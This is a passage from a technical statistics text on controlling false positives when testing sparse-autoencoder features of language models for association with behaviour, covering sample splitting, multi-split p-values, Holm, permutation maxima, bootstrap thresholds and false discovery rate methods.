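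The screening step may still be a reasonable heuristic. It keeps about 338,000 tokens for 32 models, far more than the theorem covers, and keeping so many does more to protect relevant tokens than the theorem can at this sample size. The paper also reports that its results hold up in robustness checks, including a check of whether the regression generalises to unseen models. Good predictions on unseen models would be evidence that the chosen tokens predict benchmark scores, but many different sets of 30 tokens could predict them equally well, including sets that leave out relevant tokens.

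## Confirming the survivors on fresh samples

Suppose a researcher screens 24,576 features on 300 prompts, keeps the top 50, and then tests those 50 on the same prompts with Bonferroni's threshold of 0.001. Suppose also that no feature is related to the behaviour. About 25 of the 24,576 features will still have p-values below 0.001 by chance, and all of them will be on the shortlist because they have the largest correlations. The researcher will then report about 25 false positives, although the procedure is meant to keep the chance of reporting any to at most 5%.

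The threshold would be right for 50 features chosen in advance. Here the 50 were selected from 24,576, and a correction for 50 tests doesn't account for that selection. *Beyond Support in Two-Stage Variable Selection* (Bécu, Grandvalet and colleagues, 2015) describes the same bias, known as Freedman's paradox, in regressions fitted to the same data used to select their variables.

Fresh prompts remove the bias, and the proof is short. Let $D_1$ be the screening sample and $D_2$ the confirmation sample, independent of each other. Let $S$ be the shortlist of $d$ features, computed from $D_1$ alone, and let $N$ be the set of features for which the null hypothesis is true. Once $D_1$ is given, $S$ is a fixed list, and $D_2$ behaves exactly as it would if the researcher had written the list down years earlier. A valid p-value computed from $D_2$ for a feature in $N$ therefore falls below $\alpha/d$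 with probability at most $\alpha/d$. Adding up these probabilities gives

$$P(V \geq 1 \mid D_1) \;\leq \sum_{j \in S \cap N} P\!\left(p_j \leq \tfrac{\alpha}{d} \,\Big|\, D_1\right) \;\leq\; d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{d} \;=\; \alpha.$$

This holds for every possible $D_1$, so it also holds on average, and the FWER is at most $\alpha$.

The argument does not depend on how the researcher made the shortlist or on how the features correlate. It also doesn't require screening to have worked. A relevant feature that screening drops is a lost discovery, but nobody tests it, so it cannot add a false positive. For the marginal null, then, the doubtful conditions of the sure screening theorem affect only how much a study finds. The error guarantee needs just two things, valid p-values and a confirmation sample that really is independent, and for language models neither is automatic. (Bonferroni's correction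 is the simplest choice here, and less strict ones exist.)

The proof has a gap for the conditional null. A feature's marginal association with the score does not depend on which other features are on the shortlist, but a regression on 50 survivors tests whether each one adds information to the other 49. An irrelevant feature can do so if it is a proxy for a relevant one that screening missed, so confirming survivors against the conditional null requires a shortlist that contains every relevant feature.

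### Screen and clean

Wasserman and Roeder designed their two-stage method, "screen and clean", to test the conditional null in a linear model. It randomly splits the data into three equal parts.

1. On the first part, make a series of candidate shortlists of different lengths. The ranking can come from marginal correlations, from stepwise regression or from the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero.
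2. Fit each candidate shortlist by least squares on the first part, measure its prediction error on the second part, and keep the shortlist with the smallest error.
3. On the third part, fit an ordinary regression to the $m$ variables on that shortlist and report those whose t-statistic exceeds $z_{\alpha/2m}$ in absolute value.

The cut-off $z_{\alpha/2m}$ is Bonferroni's correction written as a t-statistic. For 50 survivors and $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 3.29.

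Their theorem for marginal screening assumes Gaussian noise, bounded variables, a fixed number of relevant variables and coefficients that do not shrink towards zero. The maximum shortlist length $k_n$ may grow, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, and the limit on cancellation described earlier must hold. The theorem also needs small groups of variables to stay clear of exact collinearity, which a dictionary with duplicate features violates. With $\mathcal{M}_*$ again standing for the relevant variables, write $\hat S$ for the shortlist and $\hat C$ for the variables that pass the final test. Under these assumptions, $P(\mathcal{M}_* \subset \hat S)$ tends to one, the probability that $\hat C$ contains an irrelevant variable is asymptotically at most $\alpha$, and

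$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P(\hat C \subset \mathcal{M}_* \subset \hat S) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Wasserman and Roeder call this last result a confidence sandwich. A researcher can publish both lists and claim that the relevant set includes every confirmed variable and lies within the shortlist. For the marginal null, only the first part of that claim holds without further conditions, because the shortlist may be too short to include every feature that tracks the behaviour.

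The second of the three parts serves only to choose the length of the shortlist. It is tempting to save data by choosing the length and running the final test on the same half. The shortlist then depends on the test data, and the proof no longer works. Wasserman and Roeder could still guarantee error control, but only with the cut-off

$$c_n = \frac{\log\log n\,\sqrt{2k_n\log(2p)}}{\alpha},$$

which they call "hopelessly large". With $n = 500$, $k_n = 50$ and $p = 24{,}576$, it requires a t-statistic of about 1,200 instead of 3.29.

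A researcher needs no third part of the data if they fix the length of the shortlist in advance or choose it by cross-validation inside the first half. Wasserman and Roeder simulated the cross-validation option and the three-way split on data sets of 100 observations, with an intended error rate of 0.05. The results below, all with marginal screening, show the share of runs with at least one false positive and the average share of relevant variables found (the power).

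| Simulated data | Variables | False-positive rate, three parts | Power, three parts | False-positive rate, two halves | Power, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant variables | 1,000 | 0.010 | – | 0.040 | – |
| Nine relevant, all independent | 100 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Nine relevant, all independent | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| Nine relevant, neighbours correlated at 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
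| Nine relevant, neighbours correlated at 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Two relevant near-copies with opposite signs | 10 | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.183 | 0.09 |

(The published table labels the two designs the wrong way round. Its caption and the surrounding text agree with the reading given here.)

Except in the last row, the method kept false positives below 5%. Splitting the data into two halves instead of three parts raised the power considerably. Marginal screening was the weakest of the three shortlisting methods. With two halves and 1,000 variables, lasso screening found 57% of the relevant variables when all variables were independent and 74% when neighbours were correlated, compared with 29% and 19% for marginal screening. The lasso accounts for correlations among variables as it selects, which helps when the final test does so too.

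The error control fails in the last row, where the data follow the earlier example with coefficients of 10 and $-10$ except that all four variables are almost identical. Lasso screening did even worse, with a false-positive rate of 0.382 for two halves. More data did not help. With 1,000 observations, the rates were 0.187 for marginal screening and 0.481 for the lasso. A dictionary with many near-duplicate features could resemble this row more than the others.

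Wasserman and Roeder also tried the method, with lasso screening, on genetic data from 860 men in a study of bone density. They artificially strengthened three weak signals and fitted a model with 2,066 terms. Screening kept ten terms, including the three strengthened ones, and the final test kept only those three.

### One random split or many

The results of a single split depend on which prompts happen to fall in which half. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.18 with the behaviour score on 1,000 prompts, and the other 24,575 features are unrelated to the score. If the researcher screens on a random half, keeps 50 features and tests them on the other half at 0.001, roughly three in four splits of the same 1,000 prompts will confirm the feature. In the rest, it either misses the shortlist or fails the final test.

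Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this a "p-value lottery". Kravitz, Carroll and Ruppert (2019), in *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations*, cite a demonstration that the p-value from screen and clean can range from 0 to 1 on a single data set, depending on the split. The guarantee still holds if the split is chosen blindly. It fails if the researcher tries several random seeds and reports the most pleasing result, so the seed is one of the things to fix in advance.

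The remedy of Meinshausen and colleagues is to split the data many times and combine the results. In split $b$ the researcher screens on one half and computes p-values on the other, multiplies them by the length of that split's shortlist, and caps them at 1. Features that did not make the shortlist get a value of 1. After $B$ splits, feature $j$ has $B$ adjusted p-values $P_j^{(1)},\dots,P_j^{(B)}$. For a fraction $\gamma$ chosen in advance, the combined p-value is

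$$Q_j(\gamma) = \min\left\{1,\; q_\gamma\!\left(\left\{P_j^{(b)}/\gamma : b = 1,\dots,B\right\}\right)\right\},$$

where $q_\gamma$ is the $\gamma$-quantile. With $\gamma = 0.5$ this is twice the median. For the feature with a correlation of 0.18, twice the median comes to about 0.01, so it passes whatever the seed, provided the number of splits is large.

Dividing by $\gamma$ corrects for combining p-values that all come from the same data. If $Q_j(\gamma) \leq \alpha$, then the adjusted p-value of feature $j$ was at most $\alpha\gamma$ in at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected fraction of such splits divided by $\gamma$. In any one split, the expected number of true null hypotheses with an adjusted p-value of at most $\alpha\gamma$ is at most $\alpha\gamma$. Summing the bounds over all the true nulls therefore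 shows that the probability of a false positive is at most $\alpha\gamma/\gamma = \alpha$.

A researcher may not know which $\gamma$ to choose, and picking the best one afterwards would break the guarantee. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore allow a search over all values above a minimum $\gamma_{\min}$, at a fixed price:

$$P_j = \min\left\{1,\; (1-\log\gamma_{\min})\inf_{\gamma\in(\gamma_{\min},1)}Q_j(\gamma)\right\}.$$

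They recommend $\gamma_{\min} = 0.05$, which multiplies the smallest combined p-value by about 4. At this setting, a feature shortlisted in fewer than 5% of the splits cannot pass.

Their theorems concern the conditional null in a linear model and assume that screening has the sure screening property. The proofs use this assumption only to ensure valid p-values for irrelevant variables. For the marginal null, those p-values are valid anyway, so the same proofs work with no assumption about screening.

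In simulations with 50 splits and lasso screening, the multi-split method usually found slightly more of the relevant variables than a single split did, with far fewer false positives. The single split's familywise error rate often exceeded the intended 5%, sometimes by a wide margin, while the multi-split method's did so in only a few settings. On real data with 287 DNA segments and 195 short sequence patterns that might be a protein's binding site, the multi-split method identified one pattern and a single split identified none.

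The method still misses many relevant variables when signals are weak. With 100 observations and 200 variables, ten of them relevant and equally strong, it found an average of 9.92 of the ten when they explained 94% of the variance in the outcome, 2.14 when they explained 80%, and 0.10 when they explained half. No more than 4% of the runs had any false positives. When the relevant variables explained half the variance, the adaptive lasso, which has no error control, found 7.46 of the ten but also selected 21.70 irrelevant variables.

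Part of the loss occurs because the combined p-value is conservative. Kravitz and colleagues simulated a single true null hypothesis 100,000 times, and the multi-split test rejected it 12 times, although the 5% level allows about 5,000 rejections. They propose averaging the p-values over the splits and comparing the average with its simulated distribution under the null. In their simulations with a single coefficient, this method had about the right error rate and nearly the power of the best possible test.

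### What splitting costs

If the marginal null is the one of interest, a researcher could also skip screening and test all 24,576 features on every available prompt. To compare the two designs, suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and treat the features as roughly bell-shaped. A sample correlation $r$ is then easiest to handle as $\operatorname{artanh}(r)\sqrt{n-3}$, which has a variance of about 1. A test with Bonferroni's correction for $m$ features has 80% power to detect a true correlation $\rho$ when

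$$\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)\,\sqrt{n-3} = z_{\alpha/2m} + 0.84.$$

For a single test of the whole dictionary, $m = 24{,}576$ and $z_{\alpha/2m} = 4.75$, so the right-hand side is 5.59 and $\rho$ is about 0.175. With 500 prompts for screening and 500 for confirming a shortlist of 50, $z_{\alpha/2m}$ falls to 3.29, but the confirmation test uses only 500 prompts, so $\rho$ rises to about 0.183.

The feature must also make the shortlist. The fiftieth strongest chance correlation over 500 prompts is about 0.14, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.183 exceeds it only 85% of the time, which cuts the overall power to 68%. Reaching 80% overall requires a true correlation of about 0.197, which the single test would detect 94% of the time.

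The table gives the power of each design and of a third, which screens on half the prompts and then tests the shortlist on all 1,000.

| True correlation | Test all 24,576 features on 1,000 prompts | Screen on 500, test 50 on the other 500 | Screen on 500, test 50 on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 51% | 32% | 43% |
| 0.175 | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.25 | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

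Other ways of dividing the prompts help little. At a true correlation of 0.175, power is about 60% whether we screen on 400 prompts and test 200 features on the other 600, or screen on 300 and test 500 features on the other 700. Power approaches 80% only as the screening sample shrinks to zero and the shortlist grows to include the whole dictionary, so splitting a fixed number of prompts gains no power for testing the marginal null.

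The third design comes from genetics, where researchers faced the choice between these designs much earlier. A two-stage genome-wide association study measures several hundred thousand genetic variants in some of its subjects, then measures only the most promising variants in the rest. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) reports that analysing both samples together at the end is more powerful than treating the second as an independent replication, because it also uses the strength of the first-stage associations.

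Such a joint analysis can't use the threshold for 50 features, because those features were chosen using half of its data. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* tests the genes that pass the first stage on all the data, but corrects for all 3,205 original genes. This is safe because any gene that passes would also have passed a single test of all 3,205 genes on all the data, but it also means the two-stage analysis can't find more than that single test does.

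Geneticists accepted the loss of power because measuring every variant in every subject cost too much. According to *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs*, two stages can lower the total cost even if each measurement in the second stage is much more expensive. For feature activations, however, reading only 50 saves almost no compute, because running a model on a prompt and encoding the result gives all 24,576 at once.

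### When a second stage is worth it

Splitting adds little work when new prompts are easy to produce. To detect a correlation of 0.175 with 80% power, the split design needs about 1,270 prompts, while the single test needs 1,000. If a script can generate and score prompts automatically, the extra 270 may take only minutes. Researchers have also often already explored an existing set of prompts and found some features that look interesting. Because they can't undo that exploration, a fresh sample is the simplest way to get a valid test.

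A second stage also pays when it involves a measurement that has to be made for each feature separately. Removing a feature's contribution and running the model again takes a separate run for every feature and prompt. Having people or another model judge whether a text contains the concept that a feature seems to represent has a similar cost. Nobody would do either for a whole dictionary, but 50 features are manageable. (Expensive behaviour scores are no argument for screening, because a prompt needs its score in either design.)

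The third reason is that the validity proof holds whatever happens in the first stage, so a researcher can compare pooling rules, read the prompts on which a feature is most active, drop features that look like artefacts and revise the shortlist by hand. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows why this is useful. The twelve features that first ranked as most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an intervention, so the selection rule had to change to require at least 60 occurrences.

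Carlson, by contrast, does not filter features by the outcome at all, partly because a filter gives the researcher one more choice to exploit and could remove features that matter but explain little variation. Carlson accepts that tests can still be valid after such filtering if the researcher splits the sample. Changes to the shortlist then cannot affect the fresh prompts, so the concern about an extra choice is more about reproducibility than error rates.

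The freedom that splitting the prompts gives a researcher is less useful when the options can be listed in advance. With 20 dictionaries to choose from, a single test of all 491,520 features on 1,000 prompts has 80% power at a true correlation of about 0.19. Screening all of them on half the prompts and confirming 50 on the other half requires a correlation of about 0.22 for the same power. Splitting helps with choices that can't be listed beforehand, such as a judgement made after reading examples.

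For the conditional null, screening keeps the advantage described earlier: it makes an ordinary regression possible.

A researcher who splits the data can also use the screening sample to find the direction of each association. The confirmation test can then be one-sided, which lowers the correlation needed for 80% overall power from 0.197 to about 0.192. Bécu and colleagues also use the size of each lasso coefficient from the first stage. In the second stage, they penalise a variable more heavily if its first coefficient was small. No standard p-values exist for the penalised coefficients, so they compute p-values by randomly permuting one variable at a time. In their simulations, which controlled the FDR and not the FWER, this method raised the share of relevant variables found by 50% to 100% over existing methods.

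### Why correlations shrink on confirmation

A feature's correlation is usually smaller in the confirmation sample than in the screening sample. Features make the shortlist partly because they are related to the behaviour and partly because chance strengthened their correlations in the screening sample, and the chance part doesn't carry over to new prompts. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the association has weakened.

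Selection inflates the estimates of weak features most. Suppose again that the researcher screens 24,576 features on 500 prompts and keeps 50. Unrelated features that make the shortlist have an average absolute correlation of about 0.15 in the screening sample, but their correlations average zero on fresh prompts. A shortlisted feature with a true correlation of 0.10 has an estimated correlation of about 0.16, and one with a true correlation of 0.15 has an estimate of about 0.18. A feature with a true correlation of 0.25 almost always makes the shortlist, so selection hardly inflates its estimate.

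A researcher planning the second stage who takes an observed correlation of 0.16 literally would calculate that about 640 fresh prompts give 80% power at a threshold of 0.001. If the true correlation is 0.10, 640 prompts give only about 23% power, and reaching 80% would take about 1,700. A failure to confirm with 640 prompts would then be weak evidence that the feature doesn't track the behaviour.

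Correlations in the confirmation sample are free of this bias if the researcher reports them for all the survivors. Reporting only the features that pass the test brings the bias back, because a feature is more likely to pass when chance raises its estimated correlation. In the example, a feature with a true correlation of 0.15 that passes confirmation on 500 prompts has an average estimate of about 0.18 in that sample too. It is fairest to report the estimate and its uncertainty for all 50 survivors.

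### Selection and held-out testing in HypotheSAEs

The closest applied example comes from social science. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what distinguishes texts with different outcomes. The outcomes concern people rather than a model: which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to.

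HypotheSAEs trains a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand features on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. It then adjusts the lasso penalty until exactly 20 features remain. For each feature, a language model reads texts that activate it to different degrees and writes a description, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A second model then marks whether each description applies to each held-out text, and a regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks together.

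The held-out samples had about 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches. The significance threshold was 0.0025, which is 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 descriptions. The correction applies to each data set separately, so it bounds the probability of any false positive across all three only at 0.15. In total, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant, 15 in each data set. Three earlier methods, also with 60 candidates each, produced 24, 23 and 20 significant descriptions.

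This design is useful because checking a description takes a language model call for every text, while computing feature activations takes little compute. Two of the earlier methods check descriptions throughout the search. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either one on 200,000 reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for their own method.

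The held-out regression tests the conditional null, limited to the 20 descriptions. One significant description of congressional speeches was "discusses economic growth or growth rates". The Republican share was only 1 percentage point higher among speeches that fitted this description than among those that did not, so on its own it barely separates the parties. Some of the 15 descriptions that failed may well track the outcome but overlap with others on the list. Movva and colleagues chose this test because they wanted to count distinct findings.

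Strictly speaking, the test also confirms the descriptions and not the features behind them. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two can differ. Let $Z$ indicate whether a feature is active and $\hat Z$ whether its description applies, and let $S(\cdot)$ be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \leq \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\}},$$

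where recall and precision measure how well the description and the feature's activity match. If both are 0.8, the two differences can be at least 0.2 apart. Most of the significant headline descriptions had differences between 0.09 and 0.16, so at that level of agreement the bound would not rule out that the feature itself has no association with clicks. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the feature has to test its activation on the held-out texts directly, which costs far less than asking a language model about each one.

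## Controlling the familywise error rate when the tests are correlated

Similar features tend to pass screening together, because if one correlates strongly with the behaviour score, so do its near-copies. The 50 features that reach confirmation may therefore represent far fewer than 50 separate patterns. Bonferroni still controls the familywise error rate despite this overlap, but the correction can be much stricter than necessary.

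### Bonferroni and Holm

Let $m$ be the number of features tested and $m_0$ the number for which the null hypothesis is true, with $N$ the set of those features. The earlier proof for Bonferroni's threshold, $\alpha/m$, relied on the union bound: the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds whether the events never coincide, always coincide or are independent, so no pattern of correlation among features can push the FWER above $\alpha$ as long as each p-value is valid. (Rarely active features can make p-values invalid.)

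Holm's method is also valid under any correlation, and it never declares fewer features positive.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on up to $\alpha$.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and declare positive all the features before it.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, sets five p-values as an exercise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the two methods treat them as follows.

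| p-value | Bonferroni's threshold | Holm's threshold | Holm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | positive |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | positive |
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | stop here |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | not reached |
| 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | not reached |

Bonferroni finds one feature and Holm finds two. Holm's higher thresholds still control the familywise error rate at $\alpha$. By the union bound, the p-values of all $m_0$ true nulls are above $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At most $m-m_0$ features come before the true null with the smallest p-value, so Holm's threshold for that null is at most $\alpha/m_0$. When all the true nulls' p-values are above $\alpha/m_0$, Holm therefore stops at or before that null and rejects no true null.

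Holm's gain over Bonferroni is small unless a large share of the features pass. In the GPT-2 study, 146 of 24,576 features passed, which raised Holm's threshold by only 0.6%. Hemerik reports a regression of house prices on 279 predictors in which Bonferroni found 36 and Holm's slightly higher threshold added none. But if 40 of the 50 features that survive screening pass, Holm's next threshold is five times Bonferroni's.

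Bonferroni remains useful for reporting effect sizes. If each of 50 confidence intervals has level $1-0.05/50$, then all 50 contain their true values with probability at least 95%. Holm's method has no equally simple set of intervals.

Controlling the FWER at 5% means that at most 5% of all the studies a researcher might run, including those that find nothing, would report any false positives. A published list can still have less than a 95% chance of being free of errors. If no feature is relevant, for example, every non-empty list contains a false positive.

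### What correlation costs

The union bound adds up the tests' false positive probabilities as if no two false positives ever occurred together. When features are near-copies of each other, their false positives nearly always occur together, so the sum greatly overstates the probability of at least one false positive.

Suppose the 50 survivors form five groups of ten, with no correlation between groups, and none of them is related to the behaviour. The test statistics of two such features have the same correlation as the features themselves, so we can calculate the threshold that would give an FWER of exactly 5%. The last column shows the power that this exact threshold would give for a feature with a true correlation of 0.15, tested on 500 fresh prompts. Bonferroni's threshold is 3.29 in every row, which gives a power of 53% for the same feature.

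| Correlation within groups | FWER with Bonferroni | Exact threshold | Power with exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.28 | 53% |
| 0.5 | about 4% | 3.24 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 2.97 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 1.4% | 2.87 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.57 | 79% |

Moderate correlation between features causes almost no loss of power. The loss becomes serious only when features are close to duplicates. In the bottom row, the researcher is in effect testing five signals but correcting for 50 tests. Researchers rarely know the groups in advance, but they can estimate the right threshold from the data.

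### Estimating the threshold from the data

The most common way to control the familywise error rate when the tests are correlated is the permutation maximum, or maxT, which Westfall and Young proposed in 1993. It works as follows on a confirmation sample.

1. Compute the absolute correlation of every feature with the behaviour score.
2. Shuffle the scores among the prompts, leave the table of features as it is, recompute all the correlations and record the largest.
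3. Repeat this 999 times and add the largest correlation from the unshuffled data, which gives 1,000 maxima.
4. Declare positive every feature whose original correlation exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.

Shuffling the scores across prompts breaks their link to the features but leaves each prompt's feature values unchanged. Features that are near-copies of each other remain so in every shuffle, so their correlations with the shuffled scores rise and fall together. The largest correlation therefore tends to be smaller than it would be if the features were independent.

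The method also needs fewer permutations than Bonferroni does with permutation p-values. A p-value from 1,000 permutations cannot be smaller than 0.001, so testing a dictionary of 24,576 features with Bonferroni would take almost half a million permutations. Hemerik gives an example with five car models, ten variables, all 120 permutations and an error rate of 10%. The permutation maximum finds two variables that correlate with fuel economy. Bonferroni and Holm find none, because the smallest p-value is 1/60, and multiplying it by ten gives 1/6, which is above 10%. In a larger data set on riboflavin production, Holm rejects 53 hypotheses and the permutation maximum rejects 74.

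In exchange, the method makes a stronger assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores doesn't change their joint distribution with the features whose null is true. If this holds, the guarantee is exact at any sample size.

Dependence between prompts is one problem for shuffling. If a sample contains ten paraphrases of every question, the paraphrases of each question will have similar features and similar scores. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so the correlations it produces are too small and the threshold is too low. Bonferroni does not solve this problem, because the usual p-values are also calculated as if the prompts were independent.

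The other is a dependence that appears only in combinations of features. Two features might each be unrelated to refusal but activate together on every refused prompt where either is active, and never together on answered ones. The marginal null is then true for both, but shuffled data do not reproduce how the two features co-occur within each class. The permutation maximum therefore loses its exact guarantee, although Bonferroni's guarantee still holds.

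Shuffling the scores also removes their association with every feature, including those that a conditional test holds fixed, so this simple version tests only the marginal null.

**Stepdown versions.** As in Holm's improvement on Bonferroni, a researcher can remove the features that pass, recompute the maxima for the rest and test again with the new threshold, which is usually lower. Romano and Wolf found general conditions under which this controls the familywise error rate, and *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) gives the short proof. Removing features must never raise the threshold, and the threshold $c_N$ computed from the set $N$ of true nulls must satisfy $P(\max_{j\in N}t_j > c_N) \leq \alpha$, where $t_j$ is the test statistic of feature $j$.

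Now suppose the procedure makes a false positive, and let $j_0$ be a true null that passes at the first step where this happens. Every true null was still in the remaining set $w$ at that step, so

$$\max_{j\in N}t_j \;\geq\; t_{j_0} \;>\; c_w \;\geq\; c_N,$$

and the probability of this is at most $\alpha$, however many steps there are. The same argument explains why relevant features do no harm in the first step. Including them in the maximum can only raise the threshold.

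**The multiplier bootstrap.** Chernozhukov and colleagues replace shuffling with random weights. Many test statistics are approximately sums of one contribution per prompt, $t_j \approx n^{-1/2}\sum_i u_{ij}$. For a correlation, $u_{ij}$ is the product of the standardised feature and the standardised score. The method draws a standard Gaussian number $e_i$ for each prompt, uses the same $e_i$ for all features, and computes

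$$W = \max_j\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\,(u_{ij}-\bar u_j)\right|.$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of $W$ over many draws. Because all features share the same weights, the weighted sums have the same correlations as the contributions in the data. The usual bootstrap can require a new fit for every resample. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) explains that the multiplier version solves the estimation problem only once and then perturbs the result.

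This method does not require exchangeability, and it also covers regression coefficients, so it can test the conditional null among the survivors. It assumes independent prompts, contributions without very heavy tails, and variances bounded away from zero. Under these conditions, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the stepdown procedure keeps the FWER below $\alpha$ plus an error that shrinks as the sample grows, however correlated the features are. *High-Dimensional Econometrics and Regularized GMM* (2018) proves a similar result for Holm's method when the p-values come from a Gaussian approximation, as they usually do.

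The number of features $p$ may be far larger than the sample size $n$, but $(\log p)^7$ has to be small compared with $n$. That quantity is about 14,000 for 50 features and 10.8 million for 24,576. The theorem's constants are unknown and the method may work well with far fewer prompts, but the theorem doesn't show this for 500 prompts. For the marginal null with independent prompts, the permutation maximum seems the better choice.

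### Allowing a few false positives

A researcher who can tolerate a few errors may prefer to control the k-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false positives. The simplest method raises Bonferroni's threshold to $k\alpha/m$. The expected number of false positives is then at most $k\alpha$, and by Markov's inequality

$$P(V \geq k) \leq \frac{E[V]}{k} \leq \alpha.$$

This method also has a stepdown version. Applied to the five p-values above with $k = 2$, it declares three features positive, one more than Holm does.

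A longer list is not always more informative, because up to $k-1$ of its features may be false. Hemerik illustrates this with the 31 numerical predictors of house prices. Holm's method finds 10, and the stepdown method with $k = 5$ finds 14. If at most four of the 14 are false, at least 10 are real, which Holm's method already guaranteed. A list of fewer than $k$ features supports no claim, because $k-1$ features named at random would also satisfy the criterion.

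Carlson developed a version for autoencoder features that uses the multiplier bootstrap to estimate the distribution of the $k$-th largest statistic instead of the largest. In one application, Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which 1,033 people explained in their own words why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. They had been randomly assigned to see a tweet that either did or did not give this person "social cover" by offering an article as justification. Carlson ran the explanations through the Gemma 2 2B language model with a published autoencoder, recorded whether each feature activated anywhere in the text, and tested 12,005 features for a difference between the groups.

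With the FWER at 5%, two features passed. Both respond to references to articles and were 13 percentage points more common in explanations from the group that saw social cover. With $k = 5$, the list grew to 11, including a feature for expressions of uncertainty that was 13 points less common in that group. The relaxation was useful here because the claim that at least seven of 11 features are true positives is stronger than the claim that two of two are.

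Bonferroni would have found the same two features, since its threshold for 12,005 features is about 4.60 and the three largest published test statistics were 5.02, 4.80 and 4.29. The bootstrap made a difference only for $k = 5$. In that case, the threshold $k\alpha/m$ corresponds to a statistic of about 4.26, which only three features exceed. That threshold comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst possible dependence among the tests, while the bootstrap estimates the actual dependence.

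Carlson's theorem makes much the same assumptions as that of Chernozhukov and colleagues, but its limit on the number of features is milder, requiring $\log^5(pn)$ to be small compared with $n$. In this application, $\log^5(pn)$ is about 1.16 million, over 1,100 times the sample size. The approximation error also grows with $k^8$, and Carlson warns that $k$ has to stay quite small. As with the original theorem, the method may be accurate at this size, but simulations would be needed to show it.

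In a second application, Carlson tests 3,915 features on 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by..." and reports 818 discoveries with $k = 5$. This number means little, because the null hypothesis is that a feature has zero probability of activating, which a single activation disproves, and Carlson had already removed the features that never activated. The simultaneous confidence intervals are more useful. For example, the interval for a political commentary feature is 84% to 94% of answers. With 95% confidence, at most four of the intervals miss their true values.

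Near-copies make the relaxed target less useful. In the example of five groups of ten identical features, false positives occur ten at a time, so the probability of five or more is the same as the probability of one or more. A resampling method would therefore set the same threshold for $k = 5$ as for $k = 1$. Such clustering is a realistic concern, since seven of Carlson's 11 features have descriptions that mention articles.

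### The false discovery rate when features are correlated

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a target $q$. It finds the largest rank $i$ with $p_{(i)} \leq iq/m$, where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, and declares the first $i$ features positive. Unlike Bonferroni's method, it assumes that the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a larger p-value for one irrelevant feature makes larger p-values for the others more likely. Deng and Zhang (2022), in *Model-Free, Monotone Invariant and Computationally Efficient Feature Screening with Data-adaptive Threshold*, call such requirements nearly impossible to verify.

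The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure removes the assumption by dividing $q$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$. This sum is 4.5 for 50 features and 10.7 for 24,576. On the five p-values above with $q = 0.05$, Benjamini-Hochberg declares three features positive and Benjamini-Yekutieli declares none. Holm found two, so controlling the FDR under every possible dependence can find fewer features than controlling the stricter FWER.

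E-values avoid this factor. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. The procedure finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(iq)$, and declares those $i$ features positive. If it declares $R$ features positive, each of them has $e_j \geq m/(Rq)$, and therefore $1/R \leq q\,e_j/m$. Adding this up over the false positives gives

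$$\mathrm{FDR} \leq \sum_{j\in N}\frac{q}{m}E[e_j] \leq q,$$

whatever the dependence. The difficulty is getting e-values that are large enough. One valid conversion from a p-value is $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which turns 0.001 into about 16. To declare ten of 50 features positive at $q = 0.1$, each needs an e-value of 50, or a p-value of 0.0001. Benjamini-Yekutieli would accept 0.0044. E-values are therefore mainly useful when a researcher can build them directly, for example as likelihood ratios.

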